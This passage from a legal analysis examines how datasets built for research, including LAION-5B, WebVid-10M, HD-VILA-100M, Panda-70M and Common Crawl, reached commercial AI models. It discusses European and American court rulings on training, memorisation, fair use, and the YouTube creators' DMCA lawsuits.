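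If OpenAI had been right, a corporate group could have done its own data laundering, without an outside university, by putting a nonprofit at the top, training on works whose owners had opted out, and selling the results through a subsidiary.

The court rejected the argument briefly. Making a profit does not automatically disqualify a research body, but OpenAI had not claimed to reinvest all its profits in research or to have a public-interest mandate from the state. The result is right, but it depends on OpenAI's failure to plead either point. The judges did not explain whether a parent's nonprofit status could extend to a subsidiary. A group that did reinvest all its profits in research would have a better case.

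The Munich court looked at the organisation, whereas the Hamburg Regional Court had looked only at the activity in dispute. OpenAI would probably have lost under either test, because a paid chatbot is a commercial activity.

### Common Crawl as the collector

OpenAI said the main collector of its training data was Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the public web and publishes the result. It said the lyrics came from websites that had no robots.txt file or whose file did not bar Common Crawl's crawler. If GEMA doubted that Common Crawl respected such files, OpenAI argued, it should have investigated, since a collecting society has to monitor how others use its repertoire. OpenAI also argued that the lyrics were incidental, because Common Crawl had aimed for the widest possible collection and had no particular interest in protected works.

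The court rejected the last argument, which relied on an exception for insignificant accessories, such as a painting that happens to hang behind the subject of a photograph. That exception requires a main work for the accessory to accompany, and OpenAI had not explained why a training dataset should count as one. The judges did not have to decide the other arguments because GEMA had sued over the copies in the models and the chatbot's answers, not those in the dataset. OpenAI was liable because it provided the models, regardless of who had collected the data.

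OpenAI's argument about Common Crawl would have mattered more if GEMA had also sued over the dataset. The argument assumes that a website that admits Common Crawl's crawler also admits every company that later downloads the collection. Article 4 of the EU directive does not support this, because its exception depends on whether the owner has reserved the work against the company's own copying. A lyricist might well let a nonprofit archive the site but object to OpenAI copying it.

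OpenAI also argued that anyone who puts lyrics online without technical protection consents to ordinary uses, and that training had been an ordinary use since 2018. The court held that owners do not have to expect training, because otherwise companies could rely on implied consent to avoid the limits of the mining exception.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on its first generative AI case, Like Company v Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites and says that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the company relies on the separate right that EU law gives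 press publishers and does not claim copyright in the articles.

A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), two of them about training. Advocate General Szpunar advises the Court to declare those two inadmissible because they are hypothetical. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasons that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and that the publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training.

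GEMA could prove its case because OpenAI did not dispute having used the lyrics. A publisher that suspects its articles were laundered through somebody else's dataset may have no such admission and no way to look inside the training data. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar suggests copyright owners check whether a company has respected their opt-out by using the summaries of training data that the EU's AI Act requires.

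In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) still addresses training for completeness, but warns that on the hypothetical questions he will sometimes express "a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases. He accepts that training involves copying protected works, but considers that the general mining exception permits it as a rule. He also finds that the three-step test does not call for a different interpretation, contrary to Rosati's argument that the test rules out training a generator that competes with the works it learned from.

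*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026), a study that Google funded, reaches a similar result for different reasons. It argues that training as such is not reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns, and that the mining exception would apply in any case if there is no valid opt-out. The difference is important for owners because, if training involves no copying, a developer needs no exception for it, and an opt-out can affect only the copies made beforehand to assemble the data. On Szpunar's view, the opt-out applies to training too.

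As Cornelißen describes the opinion, a company that relies on the exception has to meet two conditions:

- **Lawful access.** It may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of unauthorised copies), or get around technical protection.
- **Opt-outs.** It must respect machine-readable reservations, for which robots.txt is a suitable form. Terms of use can be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them.

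The second condition resembles the Hamburg appeal court's test, which also asked what software could interpret at the time of copying. Neither condition depends on who collected the data. A company cannot meet them by showing that a university copied the works lawfully, because the research exemption lets universities ignore opt-outs.

Because of the word "obviously", however, a company that took copyrighted novels from a university's unlawful download page might argue that it had no reason to suspect the page was unlawful. The stricter wording of recital 18 would rule out that argument, but the Court would have to adopt that wording.

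The rest of the opinion concerns chatbots that fetch articles from the web while answering a question. The company collects these articles itself, and in Szpunar's view it can infringe the publishers' right if it evades a paywall or gives an answer so close to the original wording that nobody needs to read the article. According to Rijo, Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly license this use. The Munich court reasoned similarly about implied consent.

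Opinions of Advocates General do not bind the Court, although it often follows them. If it accepts this advice on admissibility, it will not rule on training in this case. A reference from the German Federal Court of Justice in the LAION case could then be a better opportunity for it to do so.

### Training in another country

In Getty Images v Stability AI, the picture agency Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its UK copyright by copying millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped this claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The English court therefore did not decide whether the training was lawful, or whether it mattered that Stability had found the pictures through LAION's lists.

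Getty was left with a claim about importing and distributing the finished model. UK law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model met this test because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so downloadable weights could in principle qualify. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty has appealed.

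The London and Munich judgments conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges found nine texts in a model, while the London case proceeded on the basis that the weights contained none of the pictures. The developer of the same image model could lose under the London test if a claimant proved that the model had memorised a certain photograph. The London judgment rules out claims based only on how a model was made, which are the claims that would matter most for data laundering.

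GEMA has also sued Suno in Munich. Suno is an American company that generates songs from written requests. The case reached the court in 2026 and raises the issues of lawful access to the recordings and training abroad. Lawful access may be the more promising ground for owners, because a company without it cannot use the general mining exception, so the songwriter does not have to prove a valid opt-out.

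The IPKat blog post *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* argues that EU law already covers training abroad, because Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to comply with EU copyright rules wherever they trained. The post denies that this applies EU law outside the EU. If the post is right, a company breaks the AI Act when it trains a model in Tokyo on pictures whose photographer has opted out and then sells the model in Germany. That would not necessarily let the photographer sue, because Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the regulator enforces that duty. The copies made in Tokyo remain lawful under Japanese law.

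### Fair use and pirated books

In the United States, companies rely on fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market. Two lower courts have applied this defence to AI training (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The judges, both from the same federal court in San Francisco, ruled two days apart in June 2025. They agreed that training a language model can be fair use but disagreed on how much it matters where the books came from.

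In Bartz v Anthropic, three authors sued the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, including Books3, the book collection in The Pile. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a permanent library and trained models on some of them. Judge William Alsup assessed each use separately:

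- Training on the books was fair use, because the purpose was so different from that of the books themselves.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had paid for.
- Downloading pirated books to build a library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

Anthropic then agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a class action over the pirated books, about 3,000 dollars for each work.

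Under Alsup's approach, a company has to justify how it obtained its copies, and a lawful later use does not make up for an unlawful acquisition. Other people had assembled the pirate collections, but that did not help Anthropic, because it made its own copies by downloading them.

Judge Vince Chhabria took a different approach in Kadrey v Meta, a suit by thirteen authors whose books Meta had downloaded from shadow libraries to train its Llama models. He judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, which was training, so the fair use defence covered it too. The pirated source was still relevant, for instance if Meta's downloads had helped the shadow libraries survive, but the authors had no evidence of that. Chhabria ruled for Meta but stressed that it won because the authors had argued their case badly. In his view, a model that floods the market with competing books will often harm authors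 enough to defeat fair use, but these authors had produced no useful evidence of such harm. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had shared books with other users while downloading them.

Alsup's approach is better for cases with an intermediary because it requires separate justifications for getting the data and using it. The U.S. Copyright Office also assesses each act in the chain separately, and it gives nonprofit collectors no special status. It says that knowingly using a dataset of pirated works should weigh against fair use but not be decisive.

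Neither Alsup nor Chhabria ruled on a case in which a university lawfully copied books for research and then passed the copies to a company. Anthropic had bought some of its copies and pirated others, whereas this company would have done neither. The university's own copying might be fair use, but Alsup's reasoning about scans that replace a purchased copy would not help the company, because it would have paid nobody for the books. Chhabria's reasoning would help it more, because he looked mainly at what Meta did with the books and how that affected their market.

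The clearest American case of a company getting training data through an intermediary is Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence, decided in February 2025. Ross wanted to train a legal search engine on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but could not get a licence. Instead it bought about 25,000 memos from another firm, LegalEase, whose lawyers had written them using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed copyright in more than 2,000 headnotes and that its use was not fair, because Ross was building a competing product. Buying the text from LegalEase, rather than copying it from Westlaw itself, did not protect Ross. LegalEase was a paid contractor, so the court did not consider research bodies. Ross appealed.

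### Research weights in commercial hands

These rulings help clarify how the law applies to a company that buys a model trained under a research exemption. Suppose a German university trains a language model on 10,000 novels, 1,500 of which carry a valid opt-out, and the finished model can reproduce 50 of the 10,000 nearly word for word. A software company buys the weights and runs them on a server in Frankfurt.

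On the Munich court's reasoning, the company has copies of the 50 novels on its server. Those copies serve no further analysis, so the general exception does not cover them, and all 50 novelists can sue, including those who never opted out. The court held OpenAI liable for providing its models, and the company would be doing the same. It cannot defend itself by saying that the university did the training.

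The university also has a legal problem. The Munich judges refused OpenAI the research exemption because of its status, but they described the limit on memorised copies as applying to the mining exceptions in general. According to MediaLaws, the ruling covers both Article 3 and Article 4. Even if the exemption let the university keep the 50 novels in its model, selling the weights would pass on copies, and section 60d allows sharing only for joint non-commercial research or quality checks.

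The other 9,950 novelists have no claim against the company over the weights, even if they opted out, because the model learned from their books but contains no copy of them. The London judgment supports the same conclusion, since it requires a copy in the model, regardless of how somebody made the model. The rulings on memorisation therefore restrict what a model may contain, but not how it was made. A university that removes duplicate texts before training reduces memorisation, which makes its model safer for companies to buy even though it was trained on the same books.

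The sale alone does not necessarily end a German university's research status. The Munich court accepted that a research body may make a profit if it reinvests all of it in research.

The 50 novelists still have to find out that the model contains their books. A novelist who knows that a book was in the training data can ask for its text with a simple prompt and compare the output with the original, as GEMA did. The Munich court noted that if the training data is secret, researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to each next word, which is unusually high in memorised passages. Anyone can run this test on published weights, but a company that buys weights privately and offers only a chatbot can withhold the probabilities.

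Under American law, the buyer of the weights is in an even better position. The part of Bartz v Anthropic that led to the settlement concerned downloading and keeping pirated books, and a company that buys a finished model has not downloaded any. If the model has memorised none of the books, the claim over the downloads is only against whoever trained it, which may be a university with little money and no product for a court to block.

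## Image and video datasets that reached commercial models

University researchers trained Stable Diffusion, the image generator in Getty's London case, on pictures from LAION-5B, the dataset in Kneschke's lawsuit. A company then sold access to the model. Meta and Apple have trained video generators on clips that other people first collected for research. Most of the evidence comes from technical papers in which the developers named their training data.

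### How LAION built its list

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP correctly classified 76.2 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, given only the names of the categories. An earlier model of this kind had classified 11.5 per cent correctly. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures that it kept private, so outsiders could not examine the data or repeat the experiment. LAION set out to build a public substitute for this dataset.

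LAION started with Common Crawl's copy of the web and selected pictures that had a short description in the page's code. Its software downloaded them and dropped any with a caption under five characters or a file under 5 kilobytes. CLIP then scored how well each remaining picture matched its caption, with 1 being a perfect match. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26. Of the 5.85 billion pairs that remained, 2.32 billion had English captions.

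The published list includes each picture's address, caption and score, along with estimates of how likely the picture is to carry a watermark or show sexual content. It does not record whether the owner had opted out of data mining.

LAION released the list under a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit. LAION recommended the dataset for research and advised against building finished products with it, but the licence did not require users to follow this advice.

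When LAION documented the dataset, it named Hugging Face and Stability AI as sponsors. In Kneschke's case, it acknowledged receiving computing resources, but no money, from Stability. Both statements can be true if the sponsorship consisted of computing time. Sponsorship alone does not disqualify LAION from the research exemption, but one of the dataset's sponsors became its best-known commercial user.

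### From LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion

A research group at LMU Munich, a public university, developed Stable Diffusion with the start-up Runway. Stability donated the computing power, about 150,000 hours on specialised chips in Amazon's servers in the eastern United States. The developers trained the model first on the pairs with English captions, then on smaller selections of larger pictures, and finally on pictures that software had rated as attractive and unlikely to carry a watermark.

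The weights of Stable Diffusion were published in August 2022 under a licence that allows commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses. Stability AI sold access to the model through a website called DreamStudio. It trained version 2, released that November, itself on a different selection from LAION-5B. Google had also trained an image generator, Imagen, partly on the smaller LAION-400M, but did not release it at first.

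The first question of the laundering test is whether only a research exemption made the first copying lawful. For Kneschke's photograph, the Hamburg regional court's view suggests the answer is yes, while the appeal court's view suggests it is no.

Under EU law, Stability obtained something it could not lawfully have copied itself if any of the pictures had a valid opt-out. Nobody knows how many of the 5.85 billion pictures had one, because LAION did not record opt-outs. The developers made their training copies in the United States, where the research exemption does not exist and both companies and universities can argue fair use. If they had trained the model in Munich, section 60d could have let them use opted-out pictures, and Stability would have received weights that it could not lawfully have produced there itself.

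LAION attached only a recommendation to the dataset, so Stability broke no licence term when it ignored that recommendation and sold access to the model.

### Withdrawing a published list

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that were suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took its datasets offline at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and Stanford.

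LAION could not withdraw the copies of the old list that other people had already downloaded. It suggested that they delete any links missing from the new version, but nobody could make them do so. The withdrawal also did not affect the pictures that users had downloaded or the models they had trained. Thiel recommended that developers stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but many other people already had copies.

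Photographers who want their pictures removed face the same problem, but they have one advantage over owners of works in a dataset of copies. If a photographer deletes a picture from the website where LAION found it, LAION's link stops working for anyone who uses the list later. This does not help photographers who want to keep their pictures online for customers.

### Shutterstock clips in Meta's video generator

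Max Bain and colleagues, in a project led from the University of Oxford, released WebVid-10M in 2021. It lists about 10.7 million short captioned videos, some 52,000 hours in total, from the previews on Shutterstock's website. Shutterstock sells licences for stock footage and watermarks the previews with its name. The researchers stated that the UK's copyright exceptions for non-commercial research and private study authorised their use of the data.

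Meta's researchers named three sources of training data in their September 2022 paper on Make-A-Video. They used 2.3 billion image-text pairs from LAION-5B to teach the model how words relate to pictures, then WebVid-10M and 10 million clips from HD-VILA-100M to teach it how things move. They did not use the videos' captions, so they took only a ready-made selection of video addresses from WebVid-10M, the Oxford list.

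This chain comes closest to laundering in the strict sense, because the Oxford researchers relied on an exception for non-commercial research, and UK law has no exception that would have let a company copy the same clips for a commercial model. Whether Meta could lawfully copy them still depends on where it downloaded the videos. If it did so in the United States, it could argue fair use, but no court has ruled on that argument for these clips.

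It is also unclear whether Meta broke WebVid-10M's non-commercial condition. Meta published a paper and sample videos but did not release the model, so it could call the work research. Critics could answer that Meta was developing technology it hoped to use in its products. Both descriptions may be accurate, which is a weakness of any condition that depends on a company laboratory's purpose.

Shutterstock announced in January 2023 that it would license data to Meta for AI training. In 2024 it sent the makers of WebVid-10M a cease-and-desist demand, and they took the dataset offline. By then other developers had used it. A text-to-video model from a research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba became known in 2023 for producing clips with a recognisable Shutterstock watermark.

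### From Microsoft's list to Snap and Apple

Microsoft Research Asia, a company laboratory, collected HD-VILA-100M and published it in 2021 as a list of addresses and time markers for about 100 million YouTube clips. The dataset's history is now part of a lawsuit against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, by two golf channels and Ted Entertainment, the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions. The complaint (Ted Entertainment, 2026) quotes a licence that allows non-commercial research, including research by companies, but forbids using the data "or any Results" in a commercial product or to improve one.

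The word "Results" makes Microsoft's licence stricter in one respect than the EU and UK research exemptions. A company can often lawfully use weights that contain no protected expression, but the licence appears to forbid building a commercial product on them. However, someone who gets the addresses from a later dataset may never have accepted Microsoft's terms.

Snap's researchers published such a dataset, Panda-70M, in 2024. It divides 3.8 million YouTube videos into about 70.7 million clips with new captions written by AI models. Ted Entertainment alleges that Snap built it on HD-VILA-100M and trained commercial products on both. Ted Entertainment's own figures do not quite fit that account, because it counts only about 3.1 million videos in HD-VILA-100M and found eight videos by one of the golfers, Matt Fisher, in Panda-70M but only two in HD-VILA-100M. Either Snap added videos from elsewhere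 or one of the counts is wrong.

Apple then used Snap's dataset, Panda-70M. According to Claim Depot's *Class action alleges Apple secretly scraped and trained its AI on YouTube*, 14 Apple employees named it as a training source in a December 2024 paper on a video generator called STIV. The paper is good evidence that Apple trained a model on the clips, but not that it put the model in a product.

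The answer to the first question is no for both datasets. The companies Microsoft and Snap collected data for their own laboratories, and neither is known to have relied on an exemption reserved for research bodies. The second question therefore does not apply, since one company gained nothing from the other's legal status. There may still be a breach of a licence term, depending on whether the models reached products. Under the three-question test these are cases of lost or ignored conditions, although critics often cite them as laundering.

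| Dataset | Collector | Legal ground relied on | Licence terms | Commercial user | Proof of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | LAION, a German nonprofit | German research exemption; in court also the general mining exception | Any use with credit; research use recommended | Stability AI, for Stable Diffusion | The developers' description of the model |
| WebVid-10M | Researchers led from Oxford | UK exceptions for non-commercial research | Non-commercial research | Meta, for Make-A-Video | Meta's paper |
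| HD-VILA-100M | Microsoft Research Asia | None known | Non-commercial research, no products. **Possible licence breach only** | Meta, for Make-A-Video | Meta's paper |
| Panda-70M | Snap | None known | Non-commercial research. **Possible licence breach only** | Apple, for STIV; allegedly Snap | Apple's paper; for Snap's products, only allegations |

### The creators' lawsuits

YouTube creators could do little about these datasets until they learned what was in them. In September 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that at least 13 datasets covered more than 15 million YouTube videos from over two million channels. Most of the datasets left out titles and creators' names, so Reisner extracted each video's identifying code and looked it up on YouTube. *The Atlantic* also published a search tool, but a creator who finds a video in the datasets still has to prove that a particular company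 downloaded it.

Ted Entertainment and the golf channels sued Nvidia in November 2025 (Ted Entertainment, 2025). They have since filed similar suits against six other companies, and other creators have also sued. The suits against Apple, OpenAI and Amazon followed in April 2026 (Law360, *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI*).

| Defendant | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Snap | Judge refused to dismiss, 19 August 2026 |
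| Snap (second suit, by Chmura) | Complaint filed, February 2026 |
| ByteDance | Judge refused to dismiss, 2 October 2026 |
| Apple | Judge refused to dismiss, 9 October 2026 |
| Runway | Judge refused to dismiss, by early November 2026 |
| Nvidia | Hearing on dismissal, 23 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Creators opposed dismissal, 24 August 2026 |
| Amazon | Amazon asked for dismissal, June 2026 |
| Meta | Meta asked for dismissal, May 2026 |

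Ted Entertainment's suits allege violations of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, rather than copyright infringement. This section of the 1998 American law forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a work. Creators can sue under it without registering their videos with the U.S. Copyright Office, and most YouTube videos are unregistered. Because the claim concerns how a company got the videos, the creators also hope to avoid a dispute over whether training is fair use.

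The law sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of breaking a digital lock. If a court counted one act for each of the 3.1 million videos in HD-VILA-100M, the minimum would be about $620 million. Ted Entertainment argues that each clip requires a separate download and is therefore a separate violation, which would raise the minimum to $20 billion for 100 million clips. The real total would be lower, because the proposed class covers only people in the United States who uploaded original videos.

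The main dispute is whether YouTube's locks control access to videos or only prevent copying. American law forbids breaking a lock that controls access, but if a lock only prevents copying, the law forbids only dealing in tools that break it. One of YouTube's measures, a "rolling cipher", scrambles part of each video file's address so that only YouTube's player, using code that changes regularly, can find the file. Programs such as yt-dlp imitate the player and save the video.

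Nvidia argues that YouTube's technical measures only prevent copying, and that Congress allowed people to bypass such measures to make fair use of works, as Kim (2026) reports in *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*. Meta likewise denies that YouTube has any access controls, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta seeks dismissal of Ted Entertainment’s DMCA case based on YouTube videos* (2026). The creators counter, in Ted Entertainment's (2026) brief against OpenAI, that permission to stream a video does not include permission to obtain the underlying file.

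Anyone can watch these videos for free, so the cipher does not keep viewers from the work, which favours the companies. But YouTube streams the videos and withholds the files, and if the law also protects access to the files, the creators are right. The early-stage rulings so far favour the creators. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections. At the Nvidia hearing, however, the judge pressed the creators on whether they were really complaining about copyright infringement, MLex reported.

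Meta and ByteDance (2026) also argued that the creators could not sue because they had not suffered a real injury, which American courts require before they can hear a case. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected ByteDance's argument and let the suit over the MagicVideo generator continue, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

Davis reported in *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* that Snap must also answer the claims against it. Apple must do the same, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), and Runway must in New York, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimants' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. These rulings therefore do not establish that any company bypassed technical protections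 or trained a commercial model on the videos.

Apple's researchers named their dataset, but Amazon has published no such paper for its video generator, Nova Reel. Amazon calls the claim "entirely speculative" because the creators have not linked it to certain datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. The creators reply that Amazon hides its sources behind the words "publicly available". In the OpenAI suit, the creators found their videos in HD-VILA-100M, Panda-70M and HD-VG-130M, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), but this shows only that OpenAI could have used them for its video generator, Sora.

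These suits are possible because Microsoft published links to the videos instead of the files, so every user had to fetch the videos from YouTube. If Microsoft had published the files, Snap could have taken them without bypassing YouTube's controls. The creators in *Chmura v. Snap* (2026) rely on the same point when they argue that nobody can obtain files on this scale without bypassing those controls.

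Owners of pictures have mostly sued for copyright infringement. In a case that the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists brought against Stability, Runway and others, a federal judge in California let the main copyright claims proceed in August 2024. In July 2026 the car photography company Evox Productions sued Stability, Runway and the art website DeviantArt over at least 100,000 photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

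### The dataset makers' replies

LAION's main reply to complaints, including Kneschke's, is that it publishes links and holds no pictures. This is a good defence of the published list, which has no pictures for a photographer to ask LAION to delete. It does not cover the pictures LAION downloaded before publishing the list, or the selection of images that companies gained from those downloads.

The makers also say they serve open research. LAION describes its purpose as broadening access to large-scale machine learning, which only a few wealthy companies could otherwise study. CLIP supports this argument, because outsiders could not examine its training data and LAION gave them a comparable dataset. But anyone can use an open dataset, and a company with thousands of chips can do far more with it than a university department with eight. LAION's newest project, the video dataset LAION-BVD,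 covers at least 10 million hours, nearly 200 times as much as WebVid-10M, and few university laboratories could train on all of it.

The strongest defence of open datasets is that outsiders can inspect them. Kneschke found his photographs in LAION's list, Thiel found the abuse images, and Reisner could tell creators which videos the datasets contained. Andersen used a search tool built on LAION's data to support her claim, and Stability later accepted opt-outs for Stable Diffusion 3 through the same tool. None of these people could have searched the private collection used to train CLIP. Being able to inspect a dataset does not make the copying lawful or compensate anyone for it, but a rule that only discouraged open datasets would leave owners with less evidence and would not stop companies from collecting data in private.

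### What case histories can show

Commercial developers have trained models, including Stable Diffusion and Make-A-Video, on data gathered for research. The evidence is strong because it comes from the developers themselves. For Stable Diffusion, it shows that the data was used in a product that customers paid for, while for Make-A-Video and STIV it shows use only in company laboratories.

These cases cannot show how often research datasets reach commercial models. They are known mainly because engineers published papers, so companies that publish nothing are missing from the record. The number of lawsuits is no better as a measure, since the same three claimants brought seven of the nine video suits. Reisner's figure of 15 million videos counts what the datasets contain, not what companies used. Publishing has also become riskier, because the creators used Apple's paper as evidence, while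 Amazon could use its own silence as a defence. If companies stop naming their datasets, the number of documented cases could fall even as the practice spreads.

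## Text datasets that reached commercial models

Text datasets usually contain the works themselves, unlike LAION-5B and HD-VILA-100M, so a company can train on a newspaper's articles without visiting its website. Most documented cases trace back to two American collections, Common Crawl's archive of the web and the Pile, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI published at the end of 2020.

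### What Common Crawl collects

Gil Elbaz left Google in 2007, worried that its store of web data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He founded Common Crawl that year to give researchers and small businesses the kind of web archive that only large search companies had, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study based partly on interviews with Common Crawl's staff. From the start, Common Crawl wanted businesses to use its data, though it had start-ups in mind, whereas LAION recommended its lists for research only.

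*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl's archive holds over 300 billion web pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Its crawler, CCBot, saves each page's code, including the text, but usually not the images. It never copies a whole website. It scores each site by how closely the rest of the web links to it, and takes more pages from higher-scoring sites. Baack reports that these limits are partly meant to keep the archive within American fair use. Common Crawl thus relies on a defence also open to companies, rather than on a research exemption.

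Developers filter the Common Crawl archive before training on it, because it is full of menus, error messages and pornography. Common Crawl leaves most of the filtering to its users, because a researcher who studies hate speech needs pages that a chatbot developer would throw away. Google made one of the most widely used filtered versions, C4, from a single monthly crawl in April 2019. Its software kept English pages, deleted lines that did not end in punctuation, and dropped any page with a word from a list of obscenities.

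Later versions are much larger. FineWeb, which Hugging Face published in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to *GneissWeb* (2025). *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes how Hugging Face selected the most educational pages. It had a language model grade half a million passages, then trained a simpler program to imitate the grades and ran it on hundreds of millions more.

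Filters that select for good prose favour professional writers. C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news sites such as *The New York Times*, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). This gives some support to publishers' complaint that AI companies depend on their articles more than the articles' share of the web would suggest. The filters did not check for piracy, and in 2023 *The Washington Post* found b-ok.org, a pirated e-book site, among the 200 largest sources in C4.

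### How many models use it

Baack reviewed the papers describing 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of the models, or 64 per cent, had used a filtered version of Common Crawl, usually one made by someone else. The true number was probably higher, because the developers of some well-known models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, did not disclose their data.

Baack puts Common Crawl's share of the training data for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, at more than 80 per cent. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) gives 60 per cent, citing the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. Both figures are correct. Common Crawl supplied about 82 per cent of the tokens in the dataset, but OpenAI sampled the other sources more often during training, so Common Crawl made up 60 per cent of what the model processed.

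The newer figures are less careful. Common Crawl (2024) told the UK government that its archive supplies an estimated 70 to 90 per cent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. It did not explain the estimate, and it had a reason to stress the archive's importance because it was asking for a mining exception. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that an investigation by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 found the archive in the training data of thousands of models. Reisner also counted more than 50 datasets derived from it, with tens of millions of downloads. The data is widely distributed, but one developer can download a dataset many times and never train a model on it. Common Crawl still cites Baack's 64 per cent when it describes its role in AI.

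### Paywalled articles and removal requests

Reisner's main finding was that the archive contains millions of articles from publications that charge readers, including *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Atlantic* itself. Many news sites send the full text of an article to the reader's browser, along with a program that checks for a subscription and hides the text from anyone without one. CCBot does not run such programs, so it saves the complete article.

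Some publishers had asked Common Crawl to delete their articles. The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for publishers and other rightholders in Denmark, asked in July 2024, and in December Common Crawl's lawyer replied that about half of the members' content was gone. Other publishers received messages saying the removal was 50, then 70, then 80 per cent complete. Reisner checked when the archive's content files were last changed and found no changes since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website showed "no captures" of nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. Searches for more than 1,000 other domains gave similarly false results, and at least one publisher had relied on the tool to conclude that its articles were gone.

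Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) and denied lying to publishers. He wrote that CCBot obeys robots.txt, does not log in to websites and does not go "behind paywalls". Because of the archive's file format, editing a file after publication breaks its integrity. When a publisher asks for its pages to be removed, Common Crawl therefore leaves them out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools.

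The dispute over paywalls is mostly about wording. CCBot doesn't break through paywalls, since the publisher's own server sends it the text, but the archive does contain articles that publishers sell. Skrenta's explanation largely confirms what Reisner found about removals. If nobody can edit the files, a publisher who was told that half its content was gone was misled, whatever the lawyer meant by "removed". Anyone who downloads the files still gets the articles. Common Crawl could publish replacement files without them, as LAION did with its list, though that would be a big job for a small organisation with petabytes of data.

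The parties also disagree about Common Crawl's funding. Elbaz's family foundation paid for nearly everything for 15 years. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave 250,000 dollars each. Skrenta calls the AI companies' donations a small fraction of what Common Crawl needs to operate, and says that no donor controls what it collects. News/Media Alliance's *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter from an American publishers' association, attributes over 60 per cent of the money donated in 2024 to donors close to AI companies or data brokers. Both statements can be true if Common Crawl spent far more that year than it received in donations.

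### The publishers' demands in 2026

The News/Media Alliance sent Common Crawl a letter on 29 April 2026 on behalf of publishers including CNN, NBC and USA Today. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) counts them among 20 that opted out. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete their articles, ban AI uses of the archive in its terms, and state that it cannot authorise anyone to use the articles. It also quoted critics who call the arrangement "data laundering".

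The association's best evidence is Common Crawl's terms of use, which require users to cover Common Crawl's losses if somebody sues over AI training or copyright infringement. The publishers read this as an invitation to train on the archive. It at least shows that Common Crawl expected such training and wanted users to bear the legal risk.

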